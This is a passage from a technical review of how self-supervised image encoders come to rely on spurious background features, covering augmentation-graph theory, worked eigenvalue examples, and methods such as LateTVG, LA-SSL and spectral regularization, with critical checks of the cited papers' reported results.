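In *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) reach a similar conclusion without using a graph. They assume that each image is generated by hidden variables of two kinds: content, which augmentation never changes, and style, which augmentation may change and which may depend on content. They prove that an encoder recovers all of the content and nothing else if it matches the embeddings of an image's two views while spreading embeddings as widely as possible, which is roughly the InfoNCE objective with many negatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, a smooth and invertible relation between hidden variables and images, some chance that augmentation changes each style variable, and an embedding with exactly as many dimensions as the content.

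The term "content" is misleading in the study of shortcuts, because it can include the background. If cropping and colour changes leave the type of scenery recognisable, the scenery is content, just like the bird. Von Kügelgen and colleagues stress that the choice of augmentation determines what counts as content.

They tested this on Causal3DIdent, a set of rendered images of seven objects with known position, rotation, lighting and background colour. The table shows how well a classifier or regression predicted two of these variables from the embeddings of a SimCLR-style encoder. A perfect score is 1.

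| Augmentation | Object class | Background hue |
|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion only | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Small crops only | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.02 |

With small crops alone, the encoder kept the background hue perfectly but did no better than chance at identifying the object's class among seven. Adding colour distortion reversed this. The crops-only result goes against the theorem, because cropping doesn't change the object's class, so the class should count as content too. When von Kügelgen and colleagues changed the position variables directly and re-rendered the image, the encoder kept both the class and the hue. They suggest that real image augmentations violate some of their assumptions, for example by changing several variables together. The theorem is therefore a better guide to which features an encoder can keep than to which it will learn.

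Such scores are harder to interpret when content and style are correlated. In a numerical experiment with five content and five style variables, the share of style variance that a regression could predict from the embedding rose from 0.37 to 0.80 when the researchers made style depend on content. Similarly, a probe may predict a bird photo's background partly because the embedding encodes the bird, which is correlated with the background.

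When von Kügelgen and colleagues also tried embeddings with too few dimensions to hold all the content, the encoder learned a mixture of it. The augmentation graph helps explain which parts of the content an encoder keeps.

### Two classes and two backgrounds

Shen and colleagues worked out a small case with clocks and butterflies, drawn as sketches or photographed. Hamidieh and colleagues applied it to shortcuts. With birds, the four groups are waterbirds on water, landbirds on water, waterbirds on land and landbirds on land, all equally common. Given one view, let the other view of the same source belong to

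- the same group with probability $r$,
- the other class on the same background with probability $a$,
- the same class on the other background with probability $b$,
- the group that differs in both with probability $c$.

In that order of groups, the normalised matrix is

$$\bar A = \begin{pmatrix} r & a & b & c\\ a & r & c & b\\ b & c & r & a\\ c & b & a & r\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying the matrix by each pattern of signs below gives the same pattern back, scaled by its eigenvalue. The last column uses the invented values $r = 0.60$, $a = 0.25$, $b = 0.10$ and $c = 0.05$.

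| Direction | Pattern over the groups | Eigenvalue | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | + + + + | $r+a+b+c$ | 1.00 |
| Background | + + − − | $r+a-b-c$ | 0.70 |
| Class | + − + − | $r+b-a-c$ | 0.40 |
| Usual or unusual pairing | + − − + | $r+c-a-b$ | 0.30 |

The eigenvalue of the background exceeds that of the class by $2(a-b)$. The constant direction always comes first and carries no information. If $a$ exceeds $b$, an encoder with room for one more direction keeps the background and drops the class. Waterbirds on water then have the same embedding as landbirds on water, so no probe can separate them. In the example, the loss is −1.49 if the encoder keeps the background and −1.16 if it keeps the class. With room for a third direction, the encoder keeps both the background and the class, provided $b$ exceeds $c$.

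Allowing the embedding only one direction is a simplification, since real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions. But real photographs also have far more than four groups, and the class is only one of many details that survive augmentation and could take up those dimensions. The model also assigns every view to a class, although a crop of bare water shows no bird.

Equal group sizes make the class uncorrelated with the background, but the encoder can still lose information about the class here. This is consistent with the mixed results that Hamidieh and colleagues got from resampling the groups during pretraining.

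A correlation makes matters worse. Suppose that a view stays in its source's group with probability 0.754, changes only its class with probability 0.164, only its background with probability 0.062, and both with probability 0.020. With equal groups, this reproduces the example. Now let 95% of the source images in each class have their usual background. The leading non-constant direction becomes a blend of the two features, with an eigenvalue of 0.74:

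| Group | Value in the leading direction |
|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 1.33 |
| Landbirds on water | 0.67 |
| Waterbirds on land | −0.67 |
| Landbirds on land | −1.33 |

The sign along this direction depends on the background, and no threshold on it separates the two classes. To distinguish the bird from its surroundings, the encoder needs a second direction, whose eigenvalue is 0.095, compared with 0.40 for the class direction without the skew. Keeping this second direction lowers the loss by 0.009 instead of 0.16. The augmentations are the same in both cases, so the skew alone has removed most of the benefit of representing the bird separately.

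### Whether a probe prefers the background

Hamidieh and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the four-group case. According to their corollary, if same-background links are stronger than same-class links, a max-margin probe (a linear classifier that leaves the widest possible gap between the classes) will converge to using the background, even if the encoder represents both features.

Their notation makes this hard to check. They first use $\alpha$ for links between groups with the same background but different classes, and $\beta$ for links between groups with the same class but different backgrounds, then swap the two meanings in the model itself. The corollary assumes $\alpha > \beta$ and gives the background the smaller margin, although a max-margin classifier maximizes the margin.

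Using $a$ and $b$ avoids the confusion. Apart from the constant, the encoder places each group at $(\pm\sqrt{\lambda_B}, \pm\sqrt{\lambda_C})$, where $\lambda_B$ and $\lambda_C$ are the eigenvalues of the background and the class. In the balanced example, these coordinates are ±0.84 and ±0.63. The background coordinate is larger if $a > b$, but how the probe uses it depends on the labels.

If the labelled data contain all four groups equally often, a probe that uses only the background is wrong half the time. The max-margin probe gives the background zero weight and classifies every group correctly, however large $a$ is. The corollary is therefore false for group-balanced labels, as long as the encoder has kept the class information.

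If the labelled data contain only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, the max-margin probe weights each coordinate in proportion to its size. A landbird on water then gets the score $\lambda_B - \lambda_C = 2(a-b)$, where a positive score means waterbird. It gets the wrong label exactly when $a$ exceeds $b$, so the corollary holds in this case.

Labels with the usual 95% skew fall in between. All four groups are present, so a probe without a penalty can still separate the classes perfectly by ignoring the background. A penalty on large weights favours the background, because its coordinate is larger and the probe can use it with smaller weights. If the probe minimises the average squared error plus $\eta$ times the sum of its squared weights, then with the example's eigenvalues it misclassifies both unusual groups once $\eta$ exceeds about 0.23. With balanced labels, the probe gives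 the background no weight at any value of $\eta$.

Shen and colleagues use essentially the same graph but reach the opposite conclusion to the corollary. They pretrain on unlabelled sketches and photographs, fit a classifier to labelled sketches only, and prove that it also works on photographs if $r$ exceeds both $a$ and $b$, and each of those exceeds $c$. The result holds whether or not $a$ exceeds $b$. The labelled set has both classes in a single style, so style can't help predict the class. Their measurements fit this account. In encoders trained with SwAV, another method that matches views, the directions that best predicted class and domain (sketch or photograph, for example) were nearly at right angles, with average cosine similarities below 0.02.

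Hamidieh and colleagues balanced the groups before fitting their probes, so the corollary can't explain the low worst-group accuracy they measured. The likely cause is therefore the encoder or the small number of labelled images.

### Measuring the links

Nobody can compute the edge weights for real photographs because that would require every possible view of every possible image. Shen and colleagues instead use the error of a classifier that takes an augmented image from one of two groups and predicts which group its source belongs to. If the augmented images from the two groups overlap heavily, even a good classifier makes many mistakes.

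A low error shows that there are few links between groups. Both views of a source image belong in the same group, so a classifier that puts them in different groups has misclassified at least one. A classifier with error rate $\varepsilon$ can therefore separate at most a fraction $2\varepsilon$ of the pairs. A high error is harder to interpret, since the classifier may be poor.

Hamidieh and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to embeddings from CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, and tested them on augmented images. They define spurious connectivity as the average error for groups with the same shortcut value but different classes, and invariant connectivity as the average error for groups with the same class but different shortcut values. In MetaShift, which this table includes, the classes are cats and dogs, and the shortcut is whether the setting is indoors or outdoors.

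| Dataset | Spurious connectivity | Invariant connectivity | Both differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 25.3% | 11.2% | 7.8% |
| ColoredMNIST | 31.6% | 8.3% | 6.8% |
| CelebA | 10.4% | 3.7% | 2.8% |
| MetaShift | 16.3% | 13.6% | 5.0% |

On all four datasets, spurious connectivity is higher than invariant connectivity, and both are higher than the error for groups that differ in both respects. This ordering favours the background in the four-group case. The gap is wide on three datasets and narrow on MetaShift.

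These figures overstate what augmentation does, because telling two kinds of bird apart is harder than telling water from land even without augmentation. In a separate test by Hamidieh and colleagues, a linear probe on CLIP embeddings had an error of 18.9% on the worst Waterbirds group. Much of the 25.3% could come from this difficulty rather than from crops. A fair test would subtract the error on unaugmented images. Hamidieh and colleagues also used different augmentations for the measurement and the pretraining, leaving blurring out of the measurement and colour jitter out of the pretraining.

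The choice of classifier can reverse which connection appears stronger. Shen and colleagues used classifier error to measure connectivity on DomainNet, a collection of images in several styles. Classifiers trained from scratch had an error of 32.9% between classes in the same style and 27.4% between styles of the same class. Classifiers initialized from CLIP had errors of 1.4% and 4.6%. Shen and colleagues warn that the classifiers trained from scratch had little data and may overestimate connectivity.

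The estimates still have some predictive value. Across 12 pairs of DomainNet styles, Shen and colleagues fitted accuracy in the unlabelled style with the formula $(b/c)^{14.9}(a/c)^{2.7}$, which explained 78% of the variance on a logarithmic scale. With two exponents fitted to 12 data points, the result could be due to chance, but an experiment supports the importance of same-class links. On another dataset, the researchers pretrained only on the images whose domain was easiest to recognise, which should remove many of the images that connect the domains. Accuracy in the unlabelled domain was 4 to 16 percentage points lower than after pretraining on random subsets of the same size.

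### LateTVG

One could try to weaken same-background links by designing better augmentations, but that requires knowing the shortcut. Hamidieh and colleagues propose a method that doesn't, late-layer transformation-based view generation (LateTVG). It alters the encoder that processes one of the views:

1. Augment an image twice, as usual.
2. Pass one view through the encoder.
3. Make a copy of the encoder and set a fixed percentage of the weights in its last few layers to zero, starting with the smallest. Pass the other view through this pruned copy.
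4. Update the encoder so that its output for one view matches the pruned copy's output for the other. In SimSiam, the pruned copy's output is the one that training treats as a constant.
5. Repeat the pruning with the updated weights as training continues. At the end, discard the copy and fit the probe to the full encoder.

The method is meant to stop the full encoder from relying on anything that pruning destroys. *Exploring Spurious Learning in Self-Supervised Representations*, a 2022 workshop version of the work, bases the choice of late layers on a SimSiam encoder trained on ColoredMNIST, in which information about colour declined in the middle layers and grew again in the last ones. Hamidieh and colleagues add that pruning harms supervised networks most on rare examples, so they expect it to raise the loss on the minority groups and give those groups more influence on training. Neither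 argument proves that the method works, and the four-group derivation doesn't imply that it will, because the method leaves the images and their augmentation graph unchanged.

The next table gives worst-group accuracy with group-balanced probes. The shortcut in Spurious CIFAR-10 is the colour of lines drawn on the photographs. The last column gives the average result of the five best pruning settings for SimSiam.

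| Dataset | SimSiam | With LateTVG | SimCLR | With LateTVG | SimSiam, top five settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 77.5% | 83.1% | 76.7% | 82.2% | 81.8% |
| ColoredMNIST | 80.7% | 83.1% | 81.7% | 83.8% | 77.2% |
| MetaShift | 42.3% | 79.6% | 45.5% | 59.3% | 60.3% |
| Spurious CIFAR-10 | 43.4% | 61.4% | 36.5% | 40.4% | 54.6% |
| Waterbirds | 48.3% | 56.3% | 43.8% | 55.4% | 51.9% |

LateTVG beats the baseline in all ten comparisons at its best setting, but finding that setting takes information that training doesn't use. In the workshop version, the researchers chose the layers and the pruning percentage by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. The later paper reports the best result from a grid of three to five layers and five percentages. A user without group labels couldn't make that choice, and might get results closer to the averages in the last column.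 Those averages are still selected results, and on ColoredMNIST the average is below the baseline.

The 79.6% worst-group accuracy on MetaShift is doubtful because Hamidieh and colleagues report an average accuracy of 70.1% for the same method and dataset, and a classifier's worst-group accuracy can't exceed its accuracy on the whole test set. Their ColoredMNIST and Waterbirds results have the same problem, so the average and worst-group columns probably come from different models. The five best MetaShift settings average 60.3% with a spread of about 1 point, so none of them could have reached 79.6%. In the workshop version, every pruning setting listed for MetaShift reduced the linear probe's worst-group accuracy, from 27.7% to at most 20.3%. A gain of about 18 points, from 42.3% to 60.3%, is better supported than the 37-point gain that 79.6% would imply.

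On Waterbirds, plain SimSiam has an average accuracy of 50.7%, when a coin flip would score 50% in every group. The encoder has learned almost nothing about the birds that a linear probe can use. It does represent the background, since a probe in the workshop version could recognise land or water with 87% accuracy. The four-group case predicts this pattern for an encoder that drops the class, although having fewer than 5,000 training images would handicap any encoder trained from scratch. A SimSiam encoder pretrained on ImageNet reached 79.3% on the worst group without LateTVG.

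Hamidieh and colleagues repeated the connectivity measurement on the embeddings of their own encoders to check whether LateTVG weakens the links through the background. On Waterbirds, spurious connectivity is the error of a probe that has to tell waterbirds from landbirds on the same background, and invariant connectivity is the error in recognising the background for a given kind of bird. With LateTVG, spurious connectivity barely changed, from 44.9% to 44.6%, so the probe still did little better than guessing. Invariant connectivity rose from 9.4% to 13.5%. LateTVG therefore made the background somewhat harder to recognise without making the bird much easier. On CelebA, spurious connectivity fell more, from 18.9% to 15.8%.

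Hamidieh and colleagues also tested LateTVG on Hard ImageNet, a set of 15 ImageNet classes with strong background cues. They greyed out the object in each test image so that a classifier could use only the rest of the image. LateTVG lowered accuracy on these images from 61.6% to between 50.7% and 59.5%, depending on the pruning, which they interpret as less reliance on the background. But accuracy on the intact images fell by almost as much, from 79.5% to between 68.4% and 78.0%. The gap in accuracy between intact and greyed-out images was 17.9 points without LateTVG and between 17.6 and 18.5 points with it.

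## Which features are learned first, and when worst-group accuracy falls

The augmentation graph describes the encoder that would minimise the loss, but not how the encoder changes during training. Training stops after a set number of steps, so if an encoder learns the background long before the bird, worst-group accuracy depends on when training stops.

The gap between average and worst-group accuracy can widen because the worst group improves more slowly than the average, stops improving, or gets worse. Suppose that average accuracy rises from 70% to 90% between two checkpoints, and that worst-group accuracy starts at 40%, a gap of 30 points. The gap grows to 40 points if worst-group accuracy rises to 50%, to 50 points if it stays at 40%, and to 60 points if it falls to 30%. Longer training may help a group that is improving slowly, but it does nothing for one that has stopped improving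 and harms one that is declining.

For SSL pretraining, the best evidence is for slower improvement, which researchers have measured in the embeddings rather than as accuracy. Most evidence that worst-group accuracy declines comes from supervised training and fine-tuning.

### The strongest directions come first

Simon, Knutins and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stepwise Nature of Self-Supervised Learning*, worked out the order of learning for a simplified version of Barlow Twins. This SSL method has no negatives. It trains each number in an embedding to agree across the two views and to be uncorrelated with the other numbers. With a linear encoder $f(x) = Wx$, the simplified loss is

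$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert C - I\rVert^2, \qquad C = W\,\Gamma\,W^\top.$$

The matrix $\Gamma$ measures how the input features of the two views vary together, $C$ measures the same for their embeddings, and $I$ is the identity matrix. Each eigenvector of $\Gamma$ is a pattern in the input, and its eigenvalue $\gamma_j$ is large if the pattern is strong and both views share it.

If the weights start out small, the encoder learns each pattern almost independently of the others. Let $\lambda_j$ be the strength of pattern $j$ in the embedding, which is an eigenvalue of $C$. The solution that Simon and colleagues derive is equivalent to

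$$\frac{d\lambda_j}{dt} = 8\,\gamma_j\,\lambda_j\,(1-\lambda_j).$$

This is logistic growth. The strength stays near zero, rises quickly around time $-\ln\lambda_j(0)/(8\gamma_j)$, and levels off at 1. A pattern with half the eigenvalue takes about twice as long to appear. Each new pattern lowers the loss by 1, so the loss falls in steps.

The four groups of birds from the augmentation graph show how large this effect can be. If the inputs are group indicators, scaled so that $\Gamma$ equals the graph's normalised matrix, the background has eigenvalue 0.70 and the class 0.40. Starting from a strength of 0.01, the background appears at time 0.82 and the class at 1.44. When 95% of the birds in each class have their usual background, the leading blend of class and background has eigenvalue 0.74 and appears at 0.78. The direction that separates the bird from its surroundings has an eigenvalue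 of only 0.095 and appears at about 6.1, which is more than four times as long as the class took without the skew.

The encoder eventually learns the core feature only if the embedding is large enough. An embedding with $d$ dimensions has room for the $d$ strongest patterns, and the encoder stops learning new ones when it is full. If the core feature is among those patterns, the encoder learns it late but ends up representing it as strongly as the shortcut. If it isn't, the encoder won't learn it however long training continues.

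The result also supports the conjecture by Xue and colleagues that gradient descent finds minimum-norm solutions. Many encoders bring the simplified loss to zero, and of these, the ones that use the $d$ strongest patterns have the smallest weights. Simon and colleagues give what they call an informal derivation that training from small random weights leads to these solutions.

They checked the linear model on 500 pairs of crops from CIFAR-10 and found excellent agreement. They then trained ResNet-50 encoders on STL-10 photographs with Barlow Twins, SimCLR and VICReg. With small initial weights, the eigenvalues of the embeddings rose one after another, as in the linear model. With ordinary settings, the steps were less clean. The Barlow Twins and VICReg encoders seemed to learn a few directions at a time, but the directions that had grown were still clearly separated from those that hadn't.

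The theory was less accurate about which features a deep network learns. Even when Simon and colleagues used information from the trained network, their predicted embeddings captured only a little over half of the span of the real ones. They also didn't immediately see steps with BYOL. Their experiments support the claim that strong features are learned before weak ones, but they didn't label any direction as a shortcut or a core feature, so the experiments don't show that spurious features are learned before core ones.

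Strong directions can be useful. *Sharp Regret Bounds and a Task-Covariance Correction for Spectral Representation Learning* (2026) examines SimCLR encoders trained on CIFAR-100, with embeddings reduced to 64 dimensions. The 16 directions on which the two views agree most retained 82–84% of the full features' accuracy, while two directions retained 21–23%.

In some settings, training even favours the core feature. *Complementary Benefits of Contrastive Learning and Self-Training Under Distribution Shift* (2023) proves for a simple model that contrastive learning recovers both features but strengthens the core feature relative to the shortcut, provided the shortcut varies enough at random in data from the new distribution. Augmentation can have a similar effect. The analysis in *Toward Understanding the Feature Learning Process of Self-supervised Contrastive Learning* (2021) shows that an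 encoder trained without augmentation mainly learns noise shared by both views, and that augmentation breaks the correlation between the noise in the two views. With only cropping and resizing, the encoder learned some meaningful features but still learned a dense mixture of colours.

### An illustration with two strengths

The numbers in this example are invented, to show how a steadily improving encoder can give falling accuracy on a minority group. Let the strength of the core feature be $c(t)$ and that of the shortcut $s(t)$. Both start at 0.01 and grow logistically, the core feature at rate 1 to a ceiling of 1.2, and the shortcut at rate 2 to a ceiling of 1:

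$$c(t) = \frac{1.2}{1 + 119\,e^{-t}}, \qquad s(t) = \frac{1}{1 + 99\,e^{-2t}}.$$

Suppose someone fits a new probe at each checkpoint, using labelled images in which every bird has its usual background. As in the four-group case, the max-margin probe relies on each feature in proportion to its size in the embedding. The two features support the same answer on a usual example, giving a margin of $c + s$, but conflict on a minority example, giving a margin of $c - s$. The prediction is correct when the margin is positive.

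Real images vary within a group, so the accuracies below are calculated with random variation, with a standard deviation of 0.5, added to every margin. The last column shows the same calculation with a core ceiling of 0.8.

| Time | Core | Shortcut | Minority margin | Minority accuracy | Majority accuracy | Minority margin, core ceiling 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 50% | 52% | 0.00 |
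| 2 | 0.07 | 0.36 | −0.29 | 28% | 80% | −0.29 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.80 | −0.63 | 10% | 97% | −0.64 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.97 | −0.59 | 12% | 100% | −0.64 |
| 6 | 0.93 | 1.00 | −0.07 | 44% | 100% | −0.33 |
| 8 | 1.15 | 1.00 | +0.15 | 62% | 100% | −0.22 |

The minority margin falls to about −0.66 near time 3.4, crosses zero at about 6.4 and ends at +0.2. If the core ceiling is 0.8 instead, the margin recovers only to −0.2, and the probe keeps misclassifying most minority examples however long training lasts. In the model by Simon and colleagues, all learned directions have the same ceiling, so the margin would return towards zero without becoming positive. The full recovery in the table depends on the core feature having a higher ceiling than the spurious one, which their theory doesn't support.

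The core feature grows throughout, even while minority accuracy falls. A probe fitted to group-balanced labels would use only the core feature, and its accuracy on minority examples would rise from 51% at the start to 64% at time 3 and 99% at time 8. In this illustration, minority accuracy falls because the skewed probe relies on the shortcut, not because the encoder loses the core feature. Anyone who reports a decline should test both kinds of probe before concluding that the encoder got worse.

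Theories of supervised learning use similar simplifications. Park and colleagues derive the worst-group error as

$$E = \Phi\big(\tfrac12 S - \tfrac12 K\big)$$

when the minority groups do worst. Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $S$ and $K$ measure how strongly the classifier depends on the shortcut and core directions. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) also assumes that a few core and shortcut directions dominate the data, because otherwise its equations for training would involve every dimension at once.

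In supervised training, Sagawa and colleagues' early-stopped classifier on Waterbirds had 93.8% average accuracy and 6.7% worst-group accuracy. This is close to the low point of the illustration, at time 3, where weighting the majority by 95% and the minority by 5% gives about 93% accuracy on average and 10% on the minority. The resemblance is partly luck, since the illustration's numbers were invented rather than fitted to Waterbirds, and a supervised network can also recover by memorising its few minority images.

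### Slower learning on conflicting examples

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2023; journal version 2025) looked for this difference in speed during SSL pretraining in *Making Self-supervised Learning Robust to Spurious Correlation via Learning-speed Aware Sampling*. Their main test used corrupted CIFAR-10, where each of the ten classes has its own type of corruption, such as frost or pixelation. In the 95% version, 42,820 images have their class's corruption and 2,242 have a random one.

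During training, the similarity between the embeddings of an image's two views rose more slowly for the conflicting images than for the matching ones. Both sets contain all ten corruption types in similar proportions, so the difference can't simply be that some corruptions are easier to learn. The same pattern appeared at other correlation strengths and with other SSL methods.

Zhu and colleagues call the similarity an example's learning speed, although it measures the encoder's progress on that example so far, not its rate of progress. Similarity also differs from accuracy, because two views of a frosty truck can have very similar embeddings if the encoder detects the frost, whether or not it detects the truck. The result is good evidence that the encoder learns to match the views of conflicting images more slowly, but only indirect evidence about how well a probe would classify those images.

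Their remedy, learning-speed aware SSL (LA-SSL), shows the encoder the slow examples more often:

1. Train with ordinary random sampling for some warm-up epochs.
2. For every image, keep a moving average $s_i$ of the similarity between its two views.
3. Choose a low percentile of these averages as the threshold $s^*$.
4. Give each image the weight $h(s_i) = \max\{0,\; s^* - \kappa(s_i - s^*)\}$, and sample images in proportion to their weights.
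5. Update the weights every few epochs.

Zhu and colleagues set $\kappa = 10$. An image 5% below the threshold then gets three times the weight of one 5% above it, and an image 10% or more above the threshold gets no weight until a later update. The rule therefore repeats the hard images and temporarily drops some easy ones. On CelebA, results were stable over a reasonable range of thresholds but got worse with $\kappa = 5$, which distinguishes less between slow and fast examples.

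LA-SSL needs no class or shortcut labels. But an image may also have low similarity because it is blurry or because cropping changes it a lot, and LA-SSL would then repeat it for a reason unrelated to the shortcut.

The table gives accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 for two strengths of correlation. The test images have random corruptions, so this is average accuracy on shifted data, not worst-group accuracy.

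| Method | 95% matching | With LA-SSL | 99.5% matching | With LA-SSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 44.1% | 48.0% | 23.0% | 24.2% |
| Barlow Twins | 47.8% | 51.5% | 22.1% | 25.1% |
| SimSiam | 21.2% | 24.0% | 13.5% | 14.7% |
| DINO | 52.8% | 54.7% | 30.3% | 32.9% |

LA-SSL improved all four methods by 1.0 to 3.9 percentage points, both here and at the two strengths in between, but the choice of method mattered more. DINO without LA-SSL beat SimCLR with it at every strength, and SimSiam never got far above the 10% expected from guessing. In a comparison at 95%, implicit feature modification raised SimCLR's accuracy to at most 45.4%.

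Zhu and colleagues also say that SimCLR with LA-SSL outperforms Just Train Twice, a supervised remedy that trains a classifier and then gives more weight to the examples it got wrong. Their numbers don't fully support this. They list Just Train Twice's accuracies as 24.7%, 26.9%, 33.4% and 42.2% for correlations from 95% to 99.5%. This would mean that the remedy works better as the correlation gets stronger, so they may have accidentally reversed the list. If they did, LA-SSL is better at the three weaker correlations but slightly worse at 99.5%. If the order is right, LA-SSL is worse at the two strongest correlations.

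In CelebA, 2% of the men and 24% of the women have blond hair. LA-SSL raised the probe's recall for blond men (the share it identified as blond) from 37.2% to 38.9%, or about three more of the roughly 180 blond men in the test set. Precision for men (the share of those labelled blond who were blond) rose from 63.8% to 66.7%. For women, recall rose from 88.7% to 90.0% and precision hardly changed.

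The third dataset, MIMIC-CXR, consists of chest X-rays. The task is to recognise images with no medical findings, which are twice as common among patients under 90 as among older ones. LA-SSL raised recall for the older patients from 31.6% to 34.8% and precision from 37.4% to 40.0%. The area under the ROC curve, which measures how well the probe ranks images regardless of threshold, rose by 1.1 points for the older group and 1.2 for the younger. The encoder seems to have improved generally, with little sign that it became fairer to the older group.

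Zhu and colleagues created a second correlation by removing 90% of the men with no findings from the training set. Precision still improved for men, from 56.0% to 59.5%, and for older patients, from 32.7% to 34.7%. They also adapted LA-SSL to MAE by comparing embeddings of two differently masked versions of an image. On CelebA, the adapted method gave blond men higher sampling probabilities and improved both precision and recall for men.

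Zhu and colleagues got all of these results from probes fitted to the skewed training data, so the results don't distinguish better encoding of the class from weaker reliance on the shortcut.

### Flattening the spectrum

The sizes of the directions in an embedding also affect how a probe learns. Put the embeddings of $n$ images into a matrix $\Phi$, one row per image, and write its singular value decomposition as $\Phi = USV^\top$. The singular values on the diagonal of $S$ measure how much the embeddings spread in each direction. If $y$ contains the labels and $\hat y$ the current predictions of a logistic regression, the gradient for its weights is

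$$\Phi^\top(\hat y - y) = V S U^\top(\hat y - y).$$

A direction with a singular value of 4 contributes four times as much to this gradient as one with a singular value of 1, given the same error in both. The resulting change in the predictions is sixteen times as large, because the probe multiplies the weight change by the singular value again when it makes predictions. A probe therefore learns from the dominant directions first, and if these encode the shortcut, it may fit the skewed labels before it makes much use of the core feature.

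Zhu and colleagues found that the singular values declined faster after pretraining on data with a 99.5% correlation than on data with a 95% correlation. LA-SSL slowed the decline on all three datasets. This fits their explanation, but they changed the sampling, not the spectrum itself, so the flatter spectrum might be a by-product of better features rather than the cause of the higher accuracy.

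In *Mitigating Spurious Features in Contrastive Learning with Spectral Regularization*, Ghanooni, Mustafa and colleagues (2025) trace poor performance on underrepresented classes to an early reliance on the dominant singular modes. They add a term to the loss that requires no labels and pushes the eigenvalues of the embeddings' covariance matrix to be more equal. When the embeddings have a mean of zero, these eigenvalues are proportional to the squared singular values, so the term discourages a few directions from dominating.

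Ghanooni and colleagues report consistent gains in robustness and transfer to other tasks for SimCLR and SimSiam. *Spectral Dynamics of Contrastive Learning with Spurious Features*, an earlier workshop paper by Ghanooni, Wagner and colleagues, gives theoretical and empirical evidence that shortcuts tend to dominate the early modes and leave the embedding with few effective dimensions.

*Self-supervised Debiasing Using Low Rank Regularization* (2024) finds that spurious correlations bias networks towards embeddings with a lower effective rank, and that regularizing the rank can strengthen this bias and favour highly correlated features. Intervening on the rank gives stronger evidence that the spectrum plays a causal role than a correlation between flat spectra and good accuracy does.

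An encoder can have a flat spectrum without having learned the core feature. In the linear model by Simon and colleagues, every learned direction ends up with a strength of 1, so the final spectrum is perfectly flat, but the core feature is still missing if the embedding has too few dimensions. A regularizer could help more early in training, by strengthening weak directions sooner. Simon and colleagues similarly suggest speeding up training by focusing updates on directions that are still close to zero. But some weak directions contain only noise, and strengthening all of them equally would strengthen the noise too.

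Flattening can also leave a probe unable to classify examples in which two features conflict. If the background and the class have the same strength and the labelled data contain only the usual pairings, the max-margin probe in the four-group case weights them equally and gives an example with an unusual pairing a score of zero. A few labelled counterexamples could shift the weight toward the class, and they would have more influence than in an embedding where the background is much stronger.

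If the shortcut is known, another option is to suppress only that shortcut. *BiasFlow* (2026) tests a penalty on the fraction of the embedding's variance along an estimated shortcut direction. On CelebA with a ResNet-18, this penalty gave worst-group accuracies between 0.6% and 46.7% across five training methods. A penalty on differences between group averages within each class gave 61.1% to 82.8%. The paper attributes the poor results to losing useful information along the shortcut direction. The test used a single random seed, and the penalty shrinks one direction whereas Ghanooni and colleagues balance all of them, so the result doesn't show that their method would fail. It does show that an embedding can look less dependent on a shortcut and still give much worse predictions.

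### Accuracy during pretraining

Simon and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues plot eigenvalues and similarities during pretraining. *Tradeoffs Between Contrastive and Supervised Learning* (2021) comes closer to the question because it measures accuracy on seven other tasks during pretraining on ImageNet. The contrastive encoder started behind the supervised one and overtook it by epoch 15. For both encoders, accuracy on these tasks didn't always rise steadily with more pretraining.

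The curves show that more pretraining doesn't always help, but they don't show that worst-group accuracy declines, because they plot average accuracy on different tasks rather than accuracy on groups in which background and class conflict. A temporary drop could mean that the encoder was becoming more specialised to ImageNet, or it could have another cause.

A direct test would be to save the encoder at regular intervals and fit both a skewed and a group-balanced probe to each checkpoint, using the same labelled images throughout. If worst-group accuracy fell with the skewed probe but rose with the balanced one, the encoder would be improving as in the two-strength illustration. A fall with both would suggest that the encoder was losing the core feature. Repeating the runs would be essential on a dataset like Waterbirds, because its smallest training group is tiny.

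Contrastive training with labels can lose features it has already learned, as in the class collapse that Xue and colleagues observed. But an unlabelled contrastive loss has no term that rewards similar embeddings for images with the same label, so it may not discard a core feature in the same way.

Another kind of decline appeared during long training runs of DINOv3, a family of large self-supervised vision models that Meta released in 2025. The embeddings of individual image patches became less useful for tasks such as segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, while classification of whole images kept improving. The patch embeddings had become less specific to their locations, so similarities between patches matched the objects in the image less closely.

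The loss of spatial detail can be explained without a correlation between class and background. Gram anchoring addresses this loss by keeping the similarities between patches close to those from an earlier version of the model, which had better local features. A model that keeps this detail could still use the background to classify an object.

### Losing robustness during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning updates the pretrained encoder, usually with labels for a specific task. This can reduce accuracy on shifted data even if the pretrained encoder was good. *Fine-Tuning Can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared fine-tuning with linear probes on ten datasets. On average, fine-tuning was 2 percentage points more accurate on ordinary test data but 7 points less accurate on shifted data.

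They explain this with a linear model. Fine-tuning starts with a randomly initialised classifier on top of the encoder. While this classifier is poor, its errors change the encoder's features for inputs like those in the fine-tuning set. Features that matter only for other inputs hardly change, so the final classifier, which has adapted to the changed features, does not suit them. Fitting a linear probe first, then fine-tuning from it, reduces the early errors. In their experiments, this improved average accuracy on shifted data by 10 points over ordinary fine-tuning and slightly improved accuracy on unshifted data.

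In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021), Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues measured models' effective robustness during fine-tuning. Effective robustness is how far a model's accuracy on shifted data exceeds the level expected from its accuracy on unshifted data, based on models trained without the extra pretraining data. Pretrained models had effective robustness partway through fine-tuning but had largely lost it by the end.

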